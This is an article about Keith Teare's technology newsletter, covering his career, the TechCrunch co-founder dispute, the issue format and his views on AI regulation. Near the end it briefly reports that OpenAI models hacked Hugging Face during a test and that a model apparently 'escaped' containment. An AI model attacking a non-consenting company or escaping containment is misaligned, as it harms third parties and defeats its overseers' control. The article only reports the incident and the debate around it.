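# Keith Teare's "That Was The Week" newsletter: format, history and editorial stance

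## Who writes "That Was The Week", and how did it begin?

"That Was The Week" is a weekly newsletter about technology, startups and venture capital. Keith Teare, a British-born entrepreneur who lives in Palo Alto, California, writes it and publishes it on the newsletter platform Substack. Each issue contains a short editorial by Teare and linked excerpts from other people's articles that he has chosen. It comes with a recorded conversation between Teare and the writer Andrew Keen, who also airs the conversation on his interview show, Keen On America.

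### From activism to venture capital

A January 2024 note in That Was The Week describes Teare as "starting in political activism, and then tech". He was born in Scarborough in 1954 and studied at the University of Kent, according to Open to Debate's *Keith Teare*. He took part in anti-racist campaigns in Britain from 1979 to 1996. In 1988 Penguin published his book *Under Siege*, on racism and violence in Britain, under the pen name Keith Tompson, which he used because extreme right-wing groups were targeting activists at the time.

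Teare still uses some of the vocabulary of those years. In an April 2024 editorial, he agrees with a journalist at *The Economist* that the Chinese leadership's phrase "productive forces" comes from Hegel and Marx. He then equates it with the Western Enlightenment's idea of progress, and sees the same faith in innovation among Silicon Valley startups.

He moved into the internet business while he was still campaigning. In September 1994 he helped open Cyberia, an internet café in Fitzrovia, London. History of Information names four founders: Eva Pascoe, David Rowe, Teare and his wife, Gené Teare. *Coffee-time in cyberspace* (Stavrinou, 1994), a newspaper report from the day before the opening, credits only Pascoe and Gené Teare, who had first planned a women-only venue because they met so few other women online.

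Accounts of Cyberia disagree about whether it was the first internet café in the world or only in Britain. Vice's *Remembering Cyberia, the World's First Ever Cyber Cafe*, which presents a co-founder's recollections, makes the broadest claim in its title. In *Ecommerce trailblazer Eva Pascoe on how tech is still transforming retail*, Pascoe more carefully calls it the first café in the world with full internet access. Stavrinou, writing at the time, called it only Britain's first. Ivan Pope had run a "Cybercafe" with internet access from the tables at the Institute of Contemporary Arts on 12 and 13 March 1994, six months before Cyberia. History of Information calls Pope's the first internet café and Cyberia the first in the United Kingdom. The Institute is also in London, so these statements can both be true only if a weekend event does not count as a British café. The evidence therefore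 supports the narrower claim that Cyberia was the first lasting internet café in Britain.

Teare also co-founded Easynet, an early internet provider for British consumers, and then, in 1996, RealNames, which sold keywords. A company registered a word or brand name, and anyone who typed it into the address bar of Microsoft's Internet Explorer went straight to that company's page. Investors put more than $130 million into RealNames. But the whole service ran through Microsoft's browser, and in 2002 Microsoft ended the partnership and sent the traffic, about a billion page views a quarter, to its own MSN search engine. RealNames, which still had 83 employees, closed.

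Teare opposed action against large technology firms, which may be surprising from the founder of a company that died in this way. Chartable, a podcast directory, lists a July 2023 editorial of his titled "Khan and Gensler Should Be Fired". Khan and Gensler then headed the American competition and securities regulators.

After RealNames, he moved from running companies towards funding them. In 2005 he and the lawyer and blogger Michael Arrington formed Archimedes Ventures, a holding company for new internet businesses. Archimedes Labs, a Palo Alto incubator, came later. Keen On America's *Episode 1449* lists the search company Quixey and M.dot, which GoDaddy bought, among the startups Archimedes Labs backed. Teare then chaired Accelerated Digital Ventures, a British investment company, before founding SignalRank, which he still runs. SignalRank uses data to select venture investments and offers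 an index of private companies, which lets investors buy into a group of them without picking each one.

### The quarrel over TechCrunch

The one serious public dispute about Teare's record also begins with Archimedes Ventures. Arrington launched TechCrunch, a blog about startups, in June 2005. It became one of the most widely read publications in Silicon Valley, and AOL bought it in 2010. For years Teare described himself as a co-founder of TechCrunch. Arrington objected to this in February 2018 in *The Real History Of TechCrunch*, a post on his personal blog, Uncrunched.

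Arrington's complaint arose from Teare's work advising companies on initial coin offerings, in which a company raises money by selling cryptocurrency tokens. Arrington put the number of companies at more than a dozen, and some of them advertised Teare as a founder or co-founder of TechCrunch. Arrington wrote that investors were being misled, and that people asked him nearly every week about offerings he had never heard of. He wanted Teare to stop using the title and to give to charity any tokens he had earned with it.

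According to Arrington, he was working with Teare on Edgeio, another startup, when he had the idea for the blog and asked Teare for help. Teare refused and called it a waste of time. Once the site had grown, Teare claimed 75% of it because that was the split at Edgeio. The two nearly went to court, but Arrington settled the dispute by promising Teare 10% of whatever he eventually received for the company. Arrington said Teare contributed no money or work. He added that if anyone deserved to be called a co-founder, it was Heather Harde, who joined in 2007 and helped him run the company.

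Teare replied by email, and Arrington published the reply in full below his post. Teare conceded that he had not built TechCrunch and had advised against starting it, but argued that it had belonged to Archimedes, their partnership, from the start. He and Arrington had split Archimedes 75 to 25, and Arrington had insisted that neither of them could do anything outside it, which guaranteed Arrington a quarter of every project. Teare remembered supporting Arrington, going to all the early meetups and often cooking burgers for the guests. He remembered no legal threats. When it became clear that Arrington was doing the work, they shook hands on a new split of the shares, 90 to 10 in Arrington's favour.

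The two accounts agree on more than the tone of the first suggests. Both men say that Arrington built TechCrunch, that Teare thought it was a bad idea, and that Teare ended up with a tenth of it. They disagree about whether the Archimedes agreement ever covered the site. An early page of the site named Archimedes and listed Teare as an editor. This seems to support Teare, but it isn't conclusive, because Arrington says he agreed to both as part of settling the ownership dispute.

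The Hustle's *Will the real TechCrunch founder please stand up?* reached much the same conclusion that week. It described Arrington as undoubtedly the mind behind TechCrunch, accepted that the idea grew out of research he did while at Archimedes, and left open whether support of Teare's kind makes someone a co-founder. It also reported Teare as saying that he never claimed credit for the site. In his email, though, Teare disclaimed credit only for the work. He defended the title of co-founder and quoted his own LinkedIn profile, which began "I co-founded TechCrunch".

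They agreed that Teare would call himself a "Founding Shareholder" and would ask the companies he advised to correct their documents. Arrington said that he could live with this, though he still disputed parts of the email. The wording fits Teare's version better than Arrington's, since a man who was merely owed a tenth of someone else's proceeds would not have been a shareholder. It doesn't support "co-founder", which is best read, in a biography of Teare, as his former description of himself. More recent biographies mostly avoid the issue. The author's note reproduced in Reletter's *That Was The Week* lists TechCrunch among his previous companies without giving him a title there, while Keen's show notes call Archimedes the site's "original incubator".

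### When the newsletter started

The exact start date is uncertain. The earliest dated issue in the Chartable listing, from 15 April 2023, led with Substack Notes, a new feature of the platform, and linked to articles on American and Chinese plans to regulate AI. It was probably not the first issue, because about a week later Keen was already introducing his conversation with Teare as a "regular weekly show" with the newsletter's author. That conversation, episode 1449 of Keen On America, covered the same three subjects as articles linked in the 21 April issue: the end of Netflix's DVD rentals, of American computer magazines and of BuzzFeed News.

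The dates in the listing also don't always match the week of writing. Several entries about events of October and early November 2023, including the fraud trial of the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried, are dated 24 November, perhaps because Teare added them to the podcast feed together. The issue numbers don't show when the newsletter began either, since the label on the 24 February 2024 issue, "2024 #8", counts weeks from the start of that year.

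Reletter, a directory of newsletters, counted 628 issues in May 2026. At one a week, that would take twelve years and put the first issue in 2014, about three years before Substack existed. Teare may have brought an older archive with him, but it seems likelier that Reletter counts every post as an issue, since its list of recent issues includes a notice to subscribers about an Apple TV app.

The newsletter's name has been stable. Dated issues from 2023 onwards use "That Was The Week". One undated episode of Keen On America uses "That Was the Week in Tech", but that may have been a label for the conversation only. Teare published the newsletter on Substack throughout 2023, as shown by his year-end ranking of that year's issues by how many people had opened them there. Between the issues of 24 February and 2 March 2024, the subscription link changed from a Substack address to the newsletter's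 own domain, thatwastheweek.com, though Substack continued to host it.

### Who pays and who reads

The newsletter nominally has a paywall. Its standing description lists "a video and podcast for paid subscribers" but also offers every free subscriber six months of the paid version at no charge. The offer still appeared in June 2026 on the page of Gillmor Gang, a Substack publication that recommends Teare's newsletter.

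In practice, Teare has made much of the show free. Many issues from the spring of 2024 end with a line that marks the episode as public and invites listeners to subscribe for bonus material. Teare (2025) put the same line under a 40-minute episode of 29 November 2025.

For the size of the audience the best figures are Teare's own, and they are for 2023. In an entry of 29 December that year in That Was The Week, he expected the total for the year to reach about 250,000 views on Substack, from 150,000 users. He also posted the newsletter on other networks, and gave his following there:

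| Where | Teare's figure, December 2023 |
|---|---|
| Substack, views in the year | about 250,000 |
| Substack, users in the year | 150,000 |
| LinkedIn, followers and contacts | over 60,000 |
| X, followers | 6,500 |
| Facebook, friends | 4,800 |
| Facebook, further followers | about 35,000 |

A quarter of a million views in a year is roughly 5,000 a week, and fewer than two for each of the 150,000 users. Most of those users must have visited only once or twice, so 150,000 is not the number of subscribers. The followers on the other networks overlap with one another and with the Substack readers, and many presumably followed Teare for other reasons or before the newsletter existed.

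Later counts cover Teare's output but give little information about his audience. Reletter counted 628 issues, and PodStatus' *That Was The Week* (2026) counted 107 podcast episodes, the latest from 28 March 2026. Reletter also estimates subscriber numbers, but only for paying customers.

### A stake in the subject

Teare covers venture capital in the newsletter and also sells a product in that market through the company SignalRank. He is open about this. His author's note begins with SignalRank, and the 2024 issue *Dreams and Nightmares* includes the company's account in the list of people he thanks.

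SignalRank's business depends on the idea that using data is a better way to choose investments than relying on typical fund managers, and Teare has returned to that idea repeatedly in the newsletter. A July 2023 editorial was titled "Data-First Venture is Coming". The issue of 29 March 2024, "Data Driven Investing", linked to articles on automating startup screening. In *Vision Pro is a Hit*, from February 2024, Teare argued that the true customer of venture capital is the person who puts up the money and that the entrepreneur is a supplier, and he recommended an essay that proposed spreading early investments over far more founders. These arguments may be right, but they are also very close to what the head of an index company would tell a prospective client.

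There is a family connection too. Gené Teare works on venture funding data at Crunchbase, and her figures turn up regularly among the links.

None of this shows that Teare distorts the evidence. He warns readers that he often links to articles he entirely disagrees with, and in the summer of 2023 he included one called "Indexing Venture and Other Fool's Errands", though it was unlikely to help his business. His business interest matters most when he gives his own opinion, and it extends beyond venture capital. By February 2024, he was linking to a report that AI companies led the creation of new unicorns, private companies worth a billion dollars or more. An index of the top private companies probably holds many of them, and it gains when their value rises.

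## What does an issue contain, and how did AI come to lead it?

Teare builds most issues on the same pattern. The issue of 10 May 2024, *Hating the Future*, is a useful example because a single story runs through it. On the Tuesday of that week, Apple had announced a new iPad with an advertisement called "Crush", in which a huge machine flattens a piano, a guitar and some paint. The advertisement was meant to show that one very thin iPad could do the work of all of them. Many viewers found it cruel, and Apple apologised.

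### One issue from top to bottom

The issue begins with a notice to new readers. Teare explains that he picked the articles because they interested him, and that clicking a headline opens the original. He refers readers to the editorial and the weekly video for his own opinion. The credits come next, congratulating "this week's chosen creators" and naming 21 accounts. Most belong to people whose work he links to, but the list also includes Apple and its chief executive, Tim Cook.

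The contents list has twenty links under six headings:

- Essays of the Week has seven. Two are about the advertisement and most of the others about investment.
- Video of the Week is the advertisement itself.
- AI of the Week also has seven, among them a report that OpenAI was planning a rival to Google's search engine and an account of an Air Force leader's ride in a fighter jet flown by AI.
- News of the Week has three, including the repayment of customers of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange.
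- Startup of the Week is Wayve, which works on self-driving cars.
- X of the Week, a post from the social network X, goes to Tim Cook.

The editorial comes after this list. It responds to the first link, a TechCrunch article titled "Apple's 'Crush' ad is disgusting". The writer, whom Teare calls only Devin, argued that the crushed objects stood for the material world, whose value Apple seemed to think it could squash into a screen. He added that a virtual guitar can no more replace a real guitar than a book can replace its author.

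Teare was not offended by the advertisement. He thought it was less bold than Apple's 1984 advertisement but had the same message, that the past has to go so that people can create more freely and cheaply. He called the point about the guitar incorrect and wrote that the right comparison is with digital books replacing paper ones, which has already happened. In his view, a virtual guitar can replace a real one, a better AI guitar can replace the virtual one, and traditional guitars will remain as "a choice, not a necessity".

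Teare is right about the analogy, since a guitar is a tool and the author corresponds to the guitarist. But this barely answers the writer's first complaint. Someone who values a guitar as a physical object won't be persuaded by better software, and "replaced" is a strong word for what happened to paper books, which many people still buy.

Teare treats the article he rejects rather generously. He puts it first, quotes its harshest paragraph, and includes the advertisement so that readers can judge for themselves. If Keen On America summarises him correctly, he was less polite in conversation, blaming the reaction on "snowflakes" on social networks and calling the critics "haters of the future".

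### How Teare puts it together

Teare described his routine in That Was The Week on 5 April 2024. He collected the links on Thursday evening and wrote the editorial on Friday morning, which gave him the night to think. The title usually came first. "Hating the Future" fits this timetable, since there he guessed that TechCrunch's staff had had an interesting 72 hours, about the time from Tuesday to Friday morning.

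The habit was probably new, because he wrote that he had "taken to" working this way. In a November 2023 editorial about OpenAI's latest announcements, he had told readers that it was Thursday evening, that he had had a busy day, and that he felt no urge for grandiosity. Big news could also delay an issue. Later that month, one came out a day late after OpenAI fired its chief executive, Sam Altman.

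When the title comes first, it may not match most of the links. Teare called the April issue "When is a Bubble Not a Bubble?" and noted that there was a lot about AI that week, including articles on whether AI startups were in a bubble. But he wrote that an article in *The Economist* about China's economy, not the AI coverage, had prompted the question.

Teare has mentioned using AI tools to make the newsletter a few times, always for minor tasks. In *Eyes, Ears, Hands, and Mouth*, the issue of 18 May 2024, he described asking ChatGPT for a chart comparing SignalRank's index with two stock market indexes. ChatGPT lacked the figures for one of them, the NASDAQ, so he got them from Claude, Anthropic's model, and gave them to ChatGPT, which finished the chart. He offered this as an example of AI systems working with one another, though he transferred the data between them himself.

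That autumn he posted a briefing on an issue, generated by NotebookLM, a Google tool that summarises documents. According to Keen On America, he and Keen also ran his existing editorial through it for the show. The spring 2026 issues that Reletter lists begin with a link to a summary of the video transcript, for which Teare thanks the software company Granola.

None of these statements is a claim that AI chose the links or wrote the editorial. Teare wrote a whole book with AI in a week in 2026, as he told Keen in Keen On's *Kill Bill or Kill Keith*, but that is weak evidence of how he writes the newsletter.

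### Selection without endorsement

Teare warns in the notice that he often disagrees with the articles he links to. He says he includes them because they express common opinions or provoke him to think. A link therefore shows only that Teare found an article worth reading. Readers who want to know whether he agrees with it have to look at the editorial or the video.

He made this clearer over time. In February 2024 he still promised "the best writing" on technology, startups and venture capital in the notice in That Was The Week. By May he had changed this to "my selected readings". The new wording suits the practice better, since it would be odd to call an article one of the week's best and then tell readers its argument is wrong.

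The rule works less well when the item comes from Teare's own company. On 7 June 2024, the first of six links under "AI of the Week" was "SignalRank Version 3 Improves Performance Again", which he is very unlikely to have included as a common opinion he disagreed with. It appeared above a public letter on the right to warn about the dangers of advanced AI and the news that the chip maker Nvidia had overtaken Apple in market value.

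The June item looks like promotion, whatever the intention. Its title is a claim about how well a financial product performs, and it appeared in the contents list among news reports, with no label to tell new readers that the product was the publisher's own. It also came three weeks after the chart of SignalRank's index. There is some case for placing it under AI of the Week, since SignalRank does use AI in its work, and Teare had used the heading loosely before. On 29 March 2024 he filled the section with five links about founders, hedge funds and data-driven investing, only one of which had an AI product in its title. The placement may reflect that loose use more than any plan to promote the company.

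### Sections that come and go

In the summer of 2022 the newsletter had no AI section. *Deep Minds Think Alike* (Teare, 2022), the late July issue, listed most of its links under Essays of the Week, including news items such as Meta's first fall in revenue. International Week, Startup of the Week and Tweet of the Week followed. The issue also included a gift for the holidays, a list of the 200 best dance songs. Paying subscribers got the video separately by email.

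This issue is number 320, and the ones just before it came out weekly. If Teare numbered the issues from one and rarely missed a week, the first appeared around the middle of 2016. At the same pace he would have reached about issue 520 by May 2026, so roughly a hundred of the items in Reletter's count were probably other posts.

The newsletter had an AI of the Week section by late spring 2023, and Tweet of the Week became X of the Week after Twitter changed its name. The layout remained flexible, and in the first issue of February 2024 Teare replaced the AI section with Product of the Week, which had four links about Apple's Vision Pro headset.

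Two months later, just after the first-quarter figures came out, he created a separate section for venture capital, "Venture Investing This Week", with four links. His outline for the issue of 27 April had no such heading, and by "Hating the Future" the articles on venture capital were back among the essays. At the end of November 2024 he announced a change to News of the Week.

### AI's share of the links

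The counts in the table below come from the newsletter's contents lists. The last column includes everything under AI of the Week, plus any link elsewhere whose title is plainly about AI or an AI company.

| Issue | Links in all | Under AI of the Week | About AI, whole issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late July 2022 | 18 | no such section | 1 |
| 4 February 2024 | 18 | section left out | 2 |
| 5 April 2024 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
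| 10 May 2024 | 20 | 7 | 8 |
| 18 May 2024 | 15 | 4 | 12 |
| 7 June 2024 | 19 | 6 | 11 |

The two summer issues make the fairest comparison. AI accounted for one of 18 links in the earlier issue and 11 of 19 in the later one. Only a minimum count is available for 2023. An issue from early June had at least two links under "AI of the Week", including one to OpenAI's research on mathematical reasoning.

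A handful of issues can illustrate a trend but is too small a sample to measure it. The February issue looks much like the one from 2022 because Apple had a new product out. AI's share of the 18 May issue is so high because OpenAI had just released GPT-4o, a model that people could talk to and show things through a phone camera, and Google had made its own announcements that week. That issue had fewer links under AI of the Week than the one before it, but AI took up far more of the whole issue because it had spread into the essays, the video, the news, the startup and the post from X.

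A count of links also doesn't show what Teare thought the week was about. The single AI link of July 2022 was the first essay and the main subject of the editorial. Google's AI company, DeepMind, had predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins, and Teare took this as a reason for optimism about what people can do with machines. He expected machines to enhance human abilities in almost every field over "the next decades". But that week was an exception, as the previous five issues led with layoffs and funding, sports streaming, the mood among investors, misinformation and falling markets.

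Part of the later growth in AI coverage must have come from changes in venture capital itself. The first AI link in "Hating the Future" was about the fastest-growing category of venture investment in 2024, and in April three of the five were about the new startups at Y Combinator, the startup accelerator. Once investors were putting money into AI, a newsletter about venture capital was bound to cover it more, even if its author's interests had stayed the same.

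### From "unstoppable" to the end of an age

Teare's own estimate of AI was also rising, as the descriptions of his 2023 conversations with Keen roughly show. One undated episode of Keen On America was about why AI was "now unstoppable". In episode 1762, Teare acknowledged that AI might be the most important development in technology since the invention of the internet, a large concession from someone who had made his career on the internet. By episode 1856, he was talking about "the beginning of the end of the pre AI age".

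These are one-line descriptions from Keen's show, so the wording may not be Teare's. They also make different claims. A technology can be unstoppable without being very important, and the remark about the internet was qualified with "might". The last description is the strongest because it treats AI as the start of a new period, not just a big invention. Teare made a similar claim in his own writing that autumn. Although tired, he called what OpenAI had announced "world-changing" in his Thursday editorial of November 2023.

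In the summer of 2023, though, his editorials were mostly about venture capital, with titles such as "The Venture Wreckage", "Bonfire of the Unicorns" and "Dry Powder?". AI had its own section by then but was seldom the theme. By the end of 2024 it usually was. Seven of nine issues that Teare posted on LinkedIn between October and December had AI in the title or the opening lines, and the other two were about government and Silicon Valley.

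The pattern continued with the That Was The Week episode for 29 November 2025, "The Year of Intelligence", whose description treats the week as a race between AI companies, with Google as the biggest winner. Titles are a less reliable guide for 2026. Of the three issues that Reletter lists from that spring, only "AI: Loved And Hated - Which Is It to Be?" has AI in its title. The title of the editorial "Civilization: What Is Worth Doing" doesn't mention AI either, but the editorial was about a future in which AI has made work optional, according to Keen On America's *That Sounds Incredibly Boring* (2026). The newsletter's standing description has hardly changed. It still describes a weekly look at technology, startups and investing, and doesn't mention AI.

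## What do the editorials argue about AI, regulation and ownership?

Teare's opinions about AI policy rest on a theory of progress set out in "When is a Bubble Not a Bubble?", the April 2024 editorial about China's "productive forces". He took the phrase to mean technology and people together, writing that there is no "pure" technology apart from people and how they divide up their work. In his view, productivity measures the two combined, and progress happens when people invent ways to make things with less time and effort.

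He then compared the Chinese leadership's talk of innovation with the subjects that dominate American debate, which he listed as regulation, the dangers of social media, immigration, abortion, guns and "even Climate", along with pessimism about science. He exempted only the startup world from this criticism. The comparison is uneven because it sets a government's slogans against a country's public debate, and Chinese citizens presumably have worries that their leaders leave out of speeches. Teare could also sound gloomy himself, as when he argued in a conversation about bubbles on Keen On America that China, not America, now had the disruptive spirit of Silicon Valley.

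An editorial from the autumn of 2023 has a more utopian tone. Its heading names Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who had just published a manifesto for technological optimism, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had left Google to warn about the technology. Teare opened with a passage from *The Soul of Man under Socialism* in which Oscar Wilde says a map without Utopia isn't worth looking at and expects "the community" to organise the machines that supply useful things. Wilde's view contrasts with that of Andreessen, who credits free markets with most human progress. Teare's choice of passage is a small hint that he was already thinking about who should benefit from the machines, nearly three years before he proposed a fund.

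By November 2025 Teare was explicitly asking who benefits from AI. The description of *The Year of Intelligence* (Teare, 2025) calls the idea of an AI race misleading, because innovation has no finish line. Teare preferred to ask about capabilities, capital and civics. According to the summary on Keen On America, this means asking whether AI solves real problems, whether anyone can fund an industrial rebuild costing $200 trillion (more than the world produces in a year and a half), and whether people will share the rewards fairly.

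### Canute, Khan and the Apple case

Teare has two complaints about regulators: they can't control technology, and they stretch the law when they try.

In the spring of 2023 he and Keen discussed what Keen On America called the "absurdity" of trying to pause generative AI. In May he compared regulating AI to the legend of King Canute ordering the tide to stop. In the oldest version of the story, Canute would have agreed with Teare, because he knows the sea won't obey and wants to teach his courtiers the limits of royal power. The comparison also conflicts with Teare's view a year later that technology doesn't exist apart from people and their work. If that is right, AI arrives only as fast as people build it, and laws can affect what they build, whereas a tide comes in whatever people do.

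"Khan and Gensler Should Be Fired" followed in July 2023, apparently prompted by news linked in that issue. Lina Khan's Federal Trade Commission had just failed to stop Microsoft from buying the games company Activision Blizzard, and a court had ruled against Gary Gensler's Securities and Exchange Commission over exchange sales of XRP, a cryptocurrency. The issue also linked to a report that Khan's agency was investigating OpenAI.

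Teare made his legal argument in *DOJ Shame on Us* (Teare, 2024), after the Justice Department sued Apple that March under the Sherman Act, the 1890 law against monopolisation. He began with Khan, although her agency wasn't bringing the case. In a 2017 article about Amazon, she had argued that focusing on short-term prices misses other ways a platform can hurt competition, such as using its control of data to keep rivals out. Teare concluded from this that she couldn't use the existing law because the companies she was after weren't breaking it.

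Teare also argued that being a monopoly is not a crime, and he doubted that Apple was one. Apple had about 60% of the American smartphone market. Teare relied on the technology writer Jason Snell, who said the government reached higher figures by counting revenue instead of phones, adding Samsung's share to Apple's to get 90%, and defining a smaller market of "performance smartphones" in which Apple had about 70%. Teare said this changed the meaning of words. He took it as proof that the case was political and predicted that the case would fail.

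Teare is right that American law lets a company have a monopoly, but a company breaks the Sherman Act if it gains or keeps monopoly power by shutting out competitors rather than by making a better product. In *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks*, Monaco accused Apple of doing this. The suit is civil, so Teare's references to criminality are irrelevant. Khan's article doesn't support his conclusion about her, because she was criticising how courts had come to read the law, and the phrase "consumer welfare" doesn't appear in the Sherman Act.

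ITIF, a technology policy institute in Washington, makes a better objection in *Forbidden Fruit* (2024), which points out that harming rivals is illegal only if consumers suffer too. The government's examples of consumer harm included the social stigma of the green bubbles that mark messages from other companies' phones, which ITIF thought trivial compared with higher prices.

An early ruling went against Teare's prediction. In June 2025 a federal judge, Julien Neals, refused to dismiss the case against Apple, finding the market shares alleged by the government sufficient for it to proceed. Judges at that stage assume that the facts in a complaint are true, so the ruling doesn't determine who will win, but it does show that the government didn't need a new law to bring the case. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive whose criticism of the complaint Teare called damning, predicted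 in Hardcore Software's *216. United States v. Apple (Complaint)* that the case would last at least five years.

Courts have split on Teare's wider claim that the big companies weren't breaking existing law. Google lost a Sherman Act case about its search engine in August 2024. Meta won one in November 2025 because the judge found that the Federal Trade Commission, Khan's former agency, hadn't proved the company had a monopoly.

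### "A manifesto for World War Three"

In June 2024 two of Teare's SignalRank associates mentioned "Situational Awareness", an essay on the future of AI by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Teare read all 165 pages and made it his essay of the week. He summarised it as arguing that AI is improving at an accelerating rate and a falling cost, that it will be superintelligent by 2027, and that billions of skilled bots will then solve problems together with little human help. He teased Aschenbrenner for immodesty, and for a forecast that requires readers only to "believe in" straight lines. He did not dispute the acceleration in this summary, and the following year his newsletter described an "accelerating innovation cycle".

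Teare's summary is slightly inaccurate. Aschenbrenner's lines are straight only on a scale where each step is a tenfold increase, so he was predicting very fast growth. He expected AI that could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and superintelligence later in the decade. Teare also told readers that by safety Aschenbrenner meant only preventing the theft of models, chiefly by China, and not preventing models from doing bad things. The essay spends many pages on theft, but it also has a chapter on controlling systems smarter than people, which Aschenbrenner calls an unsolved problem.

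Teare rejected Aschenbrenner's politics. Aschenbrenner wanted an American-led effort that treated superintelligence as a weapon and kept it from China, and at that point Teare felt he was reading "a manifesto for World War Three". Two months earlier, Teare had held up China's plans for innovation as an example to Americans. Aschenbrenner would answer that a secure American lead makes war less likely, since the United States could then offer China a deal from a position of strength. But a government that expects its rival to have a decisive weapon in three years has a reason to act before then, so Teare's alarm is reasonable.

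### The regulatory moat

Teare also suspects the motives of companies that warn about AI. According to Keen On America, he gave a whole issue to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer who regards the alarm about AI as a moral panic. In a conversation in spring 2026, he denied that AI was dangerous at all. Keen's *Let's Just Say It Out Loud* reports that he saw the warnings of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a sales pitch. In Teare's account, Amodei is arguing that AI is so dangerous that only Anthropic can be trusted with it, so the government should back the company and not supervise it.

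By the summer this criticism had become an accusation of building a regulatory moat, meaning rules that protect established companies because newcomers can't easily meet them. The Commerce Department had told OpenAI and Anthropic that they needed approval for who could buy their most capable models, supposedly on a voluntary basis. Keen's *Payback's a Bitch, Baby!* summarises Teare's editorial as saying that Amodei and Altman had spent more than a year "crying wolf" to bring the government in against their competitors. Teare wrote that the companies "invited the government into the room", and complained that officials were now starting to act as if they owned everything from the guest list to the plans for future products.

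The companies asked for rules. In May 2023 Altman proposed to the Senate that an agency should license the most capable models. He said that the technology could go badly wrong and that the rules shouldn't burden small companies. Anthropic says it supports rules because voluntary promises aren't enough when companies compete. It endorsed a 2025 California law, SB 53, which requires developers to publish their safety practices and puts its heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. A law that spares newcomers does little to protect established companies from competition. Licensing would protect them more, so Teare's suspicion fits Altman's 2023 proposal more closely. But by May 2025 Altman was telling the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

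The companies' invitation probably didn't bring the government in, either. In a speech in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance made much the same accusation as Teare, suggesting that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls. Officials who held this view were unlikely to accept the companies' invitation, and Platformer attributes their change of mind to a new frontier model. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* cites a report that the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to its Mythos model, apparently because it feared the model's hacking ability and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve the government as well. By July, the two companies that Teare accuses of wanting government controls were subject to them. According to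 Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), both had received the government's go-ahead for their latest models before wide release.

Teare had called Vance's speech "quite a profound moment" in conversation on Keen On America. When Keen asked what America would gain from strong European AI companies, Teare replied that America would gain from European openness, and that Vance didn't expect any European company to be able to compete. The answer is sensible, but it weakens the charge that regulation gives leading companies a moat as a general argument against regulation, because it implies that those companies can benefit just as much from a lack of rules.

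The charge that people who build AI ask for oversight to protect their market depends on Teare's belief that AI isn't dangerous. If he is right, they need some motive other than safety, and protecting their market is an obvious candidate. If the danger is real, they may simply mean what they say. Even Teare hasn't always treated Amodei as a schemer. On Keen On America, he compared Amodei to a teenager from a religious family who wants sex before marriage and feels guilty about it, which suggests that Amodei sincerely believes in the limits he wants to break.

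### The kill switch and Hugging Face

Later that summer Teare opposed a "kill switch" bill that was before Congress. According to Keen On, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill because they hoped to make their lead permanent. Keen doesn't name the bill or its sponsors, and the charge that the companies were acting cynically may be partly his own wording.

Whether such a law would protect the leaders depends on what it requires. OpenAI and Anthropic can turn off their best models because they run them on servers they control, but a developer that lets people download a model can't switch off the copies. A requirement to be able to shut down every copy would therefore burden developers of open models most, which is the best version of Teare's argument. The two companies haven't always agreed about such requirements, though. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have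 required developers to be able to shut down their largest models, while Anthropic gave it cautious support after amendments.

Teare has mixed feelings about open models too. That week Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, had published a letter supporting them. Teare pointed out that Chinese labs, cut off from large supplies of Nvidia's chips, had learned to train cheaply on the output of American models. Huang might therefore be promoting a kind of AI that needs fewer of his products.

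OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, during a laboratory test. In Keen's account, Teare argued against regulators by saying that OpenAI caught, stopped and reported the attack faster than any regulator could have. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* collects reactions to an OpenAI model that "escaped" its containment, apparently in the same incident. Senator Chris Murphy wrote that it should scare everyone and called OpenAI flippant. *The Washington Post*'s editorial writers objected to the word "escape".

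Although OpenAI's speed is a good reason to let companies handle their own emergencies, it is a weak reason to oppose a kill-switch law, which could require every company to be able to do what OpenAI did. It is also evidence only of how OpenAI responds to an attack it notices. Hugging Face, which hadn't agreed to be part of the test, might reasonably want someone other than OpenAI to check the precautions.

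Teare has some sympathy for people who want protection. He described most of AI's enemies as "good people" caught up in a great change. He recalled that when Cyberia opened in 1994, the BBC wanted to ask him only about online pornography. But he thinks regulators such as Khan treat consumers like children, and that governments can't keep up.

### The Institute of the Future

In June 2026, Teare proposed an Institute of the Future, in which politicians and technology leaders would work out how AI can benefit society, rather than leaving AI to the market. In *D-Day for AI?*, Keen names Bernie Sanders, Elizabeth Warren, Elon Musk and Altman as the sort of people who would take part. Teare's reasons were that AI is "successful capitalism" beside "unsuccessful government", and that neither left nor right has a plan.

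Teare models his proposed institute on ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, a non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names and numerical addresses. Companies, governments, engineers and users all have a say in its policies. Teare knew this field well because RealNames sold keywords as an alternative to domain names. But ICANN's job is narrow, and everyone has the same basic interest in it, because the internet stops working properly if two computers claim the same address. ICANN's decisions have force because it controls the central list of domains. Teare's institute would have to decide who gains from AI and who bears the burden, where its members' interests conflict, and Keen mentions no comparable power that would make anyone obey it.

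Keen objected mostly to the people. He wrote that the four agree on very little and that Musk and Altman hate each other. He also disliked the idea of rule by experts and doubted that AI would benefit everyone, because Teare himself expected it to wipe out many teachers' jobs. Keen wanted new political parties instead, though he didn't mention the advantage that voters can remove them.

### The Human Wealth Fund

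Keen had been asking Teare for some time how ordinary people would get a share of AI's wealth. In *Everything is possible*, Keen complained that Teare's most hopeful model was Altman's scheme to pay people in cryptocurrency for having their irises scanned. He argued that without a concrete way to redistribute wealth, abundance would go to the people who own the technology. In another conversation on Keen On America, Teare expected people who lost their work to AI to demand a decent standard of living from society.

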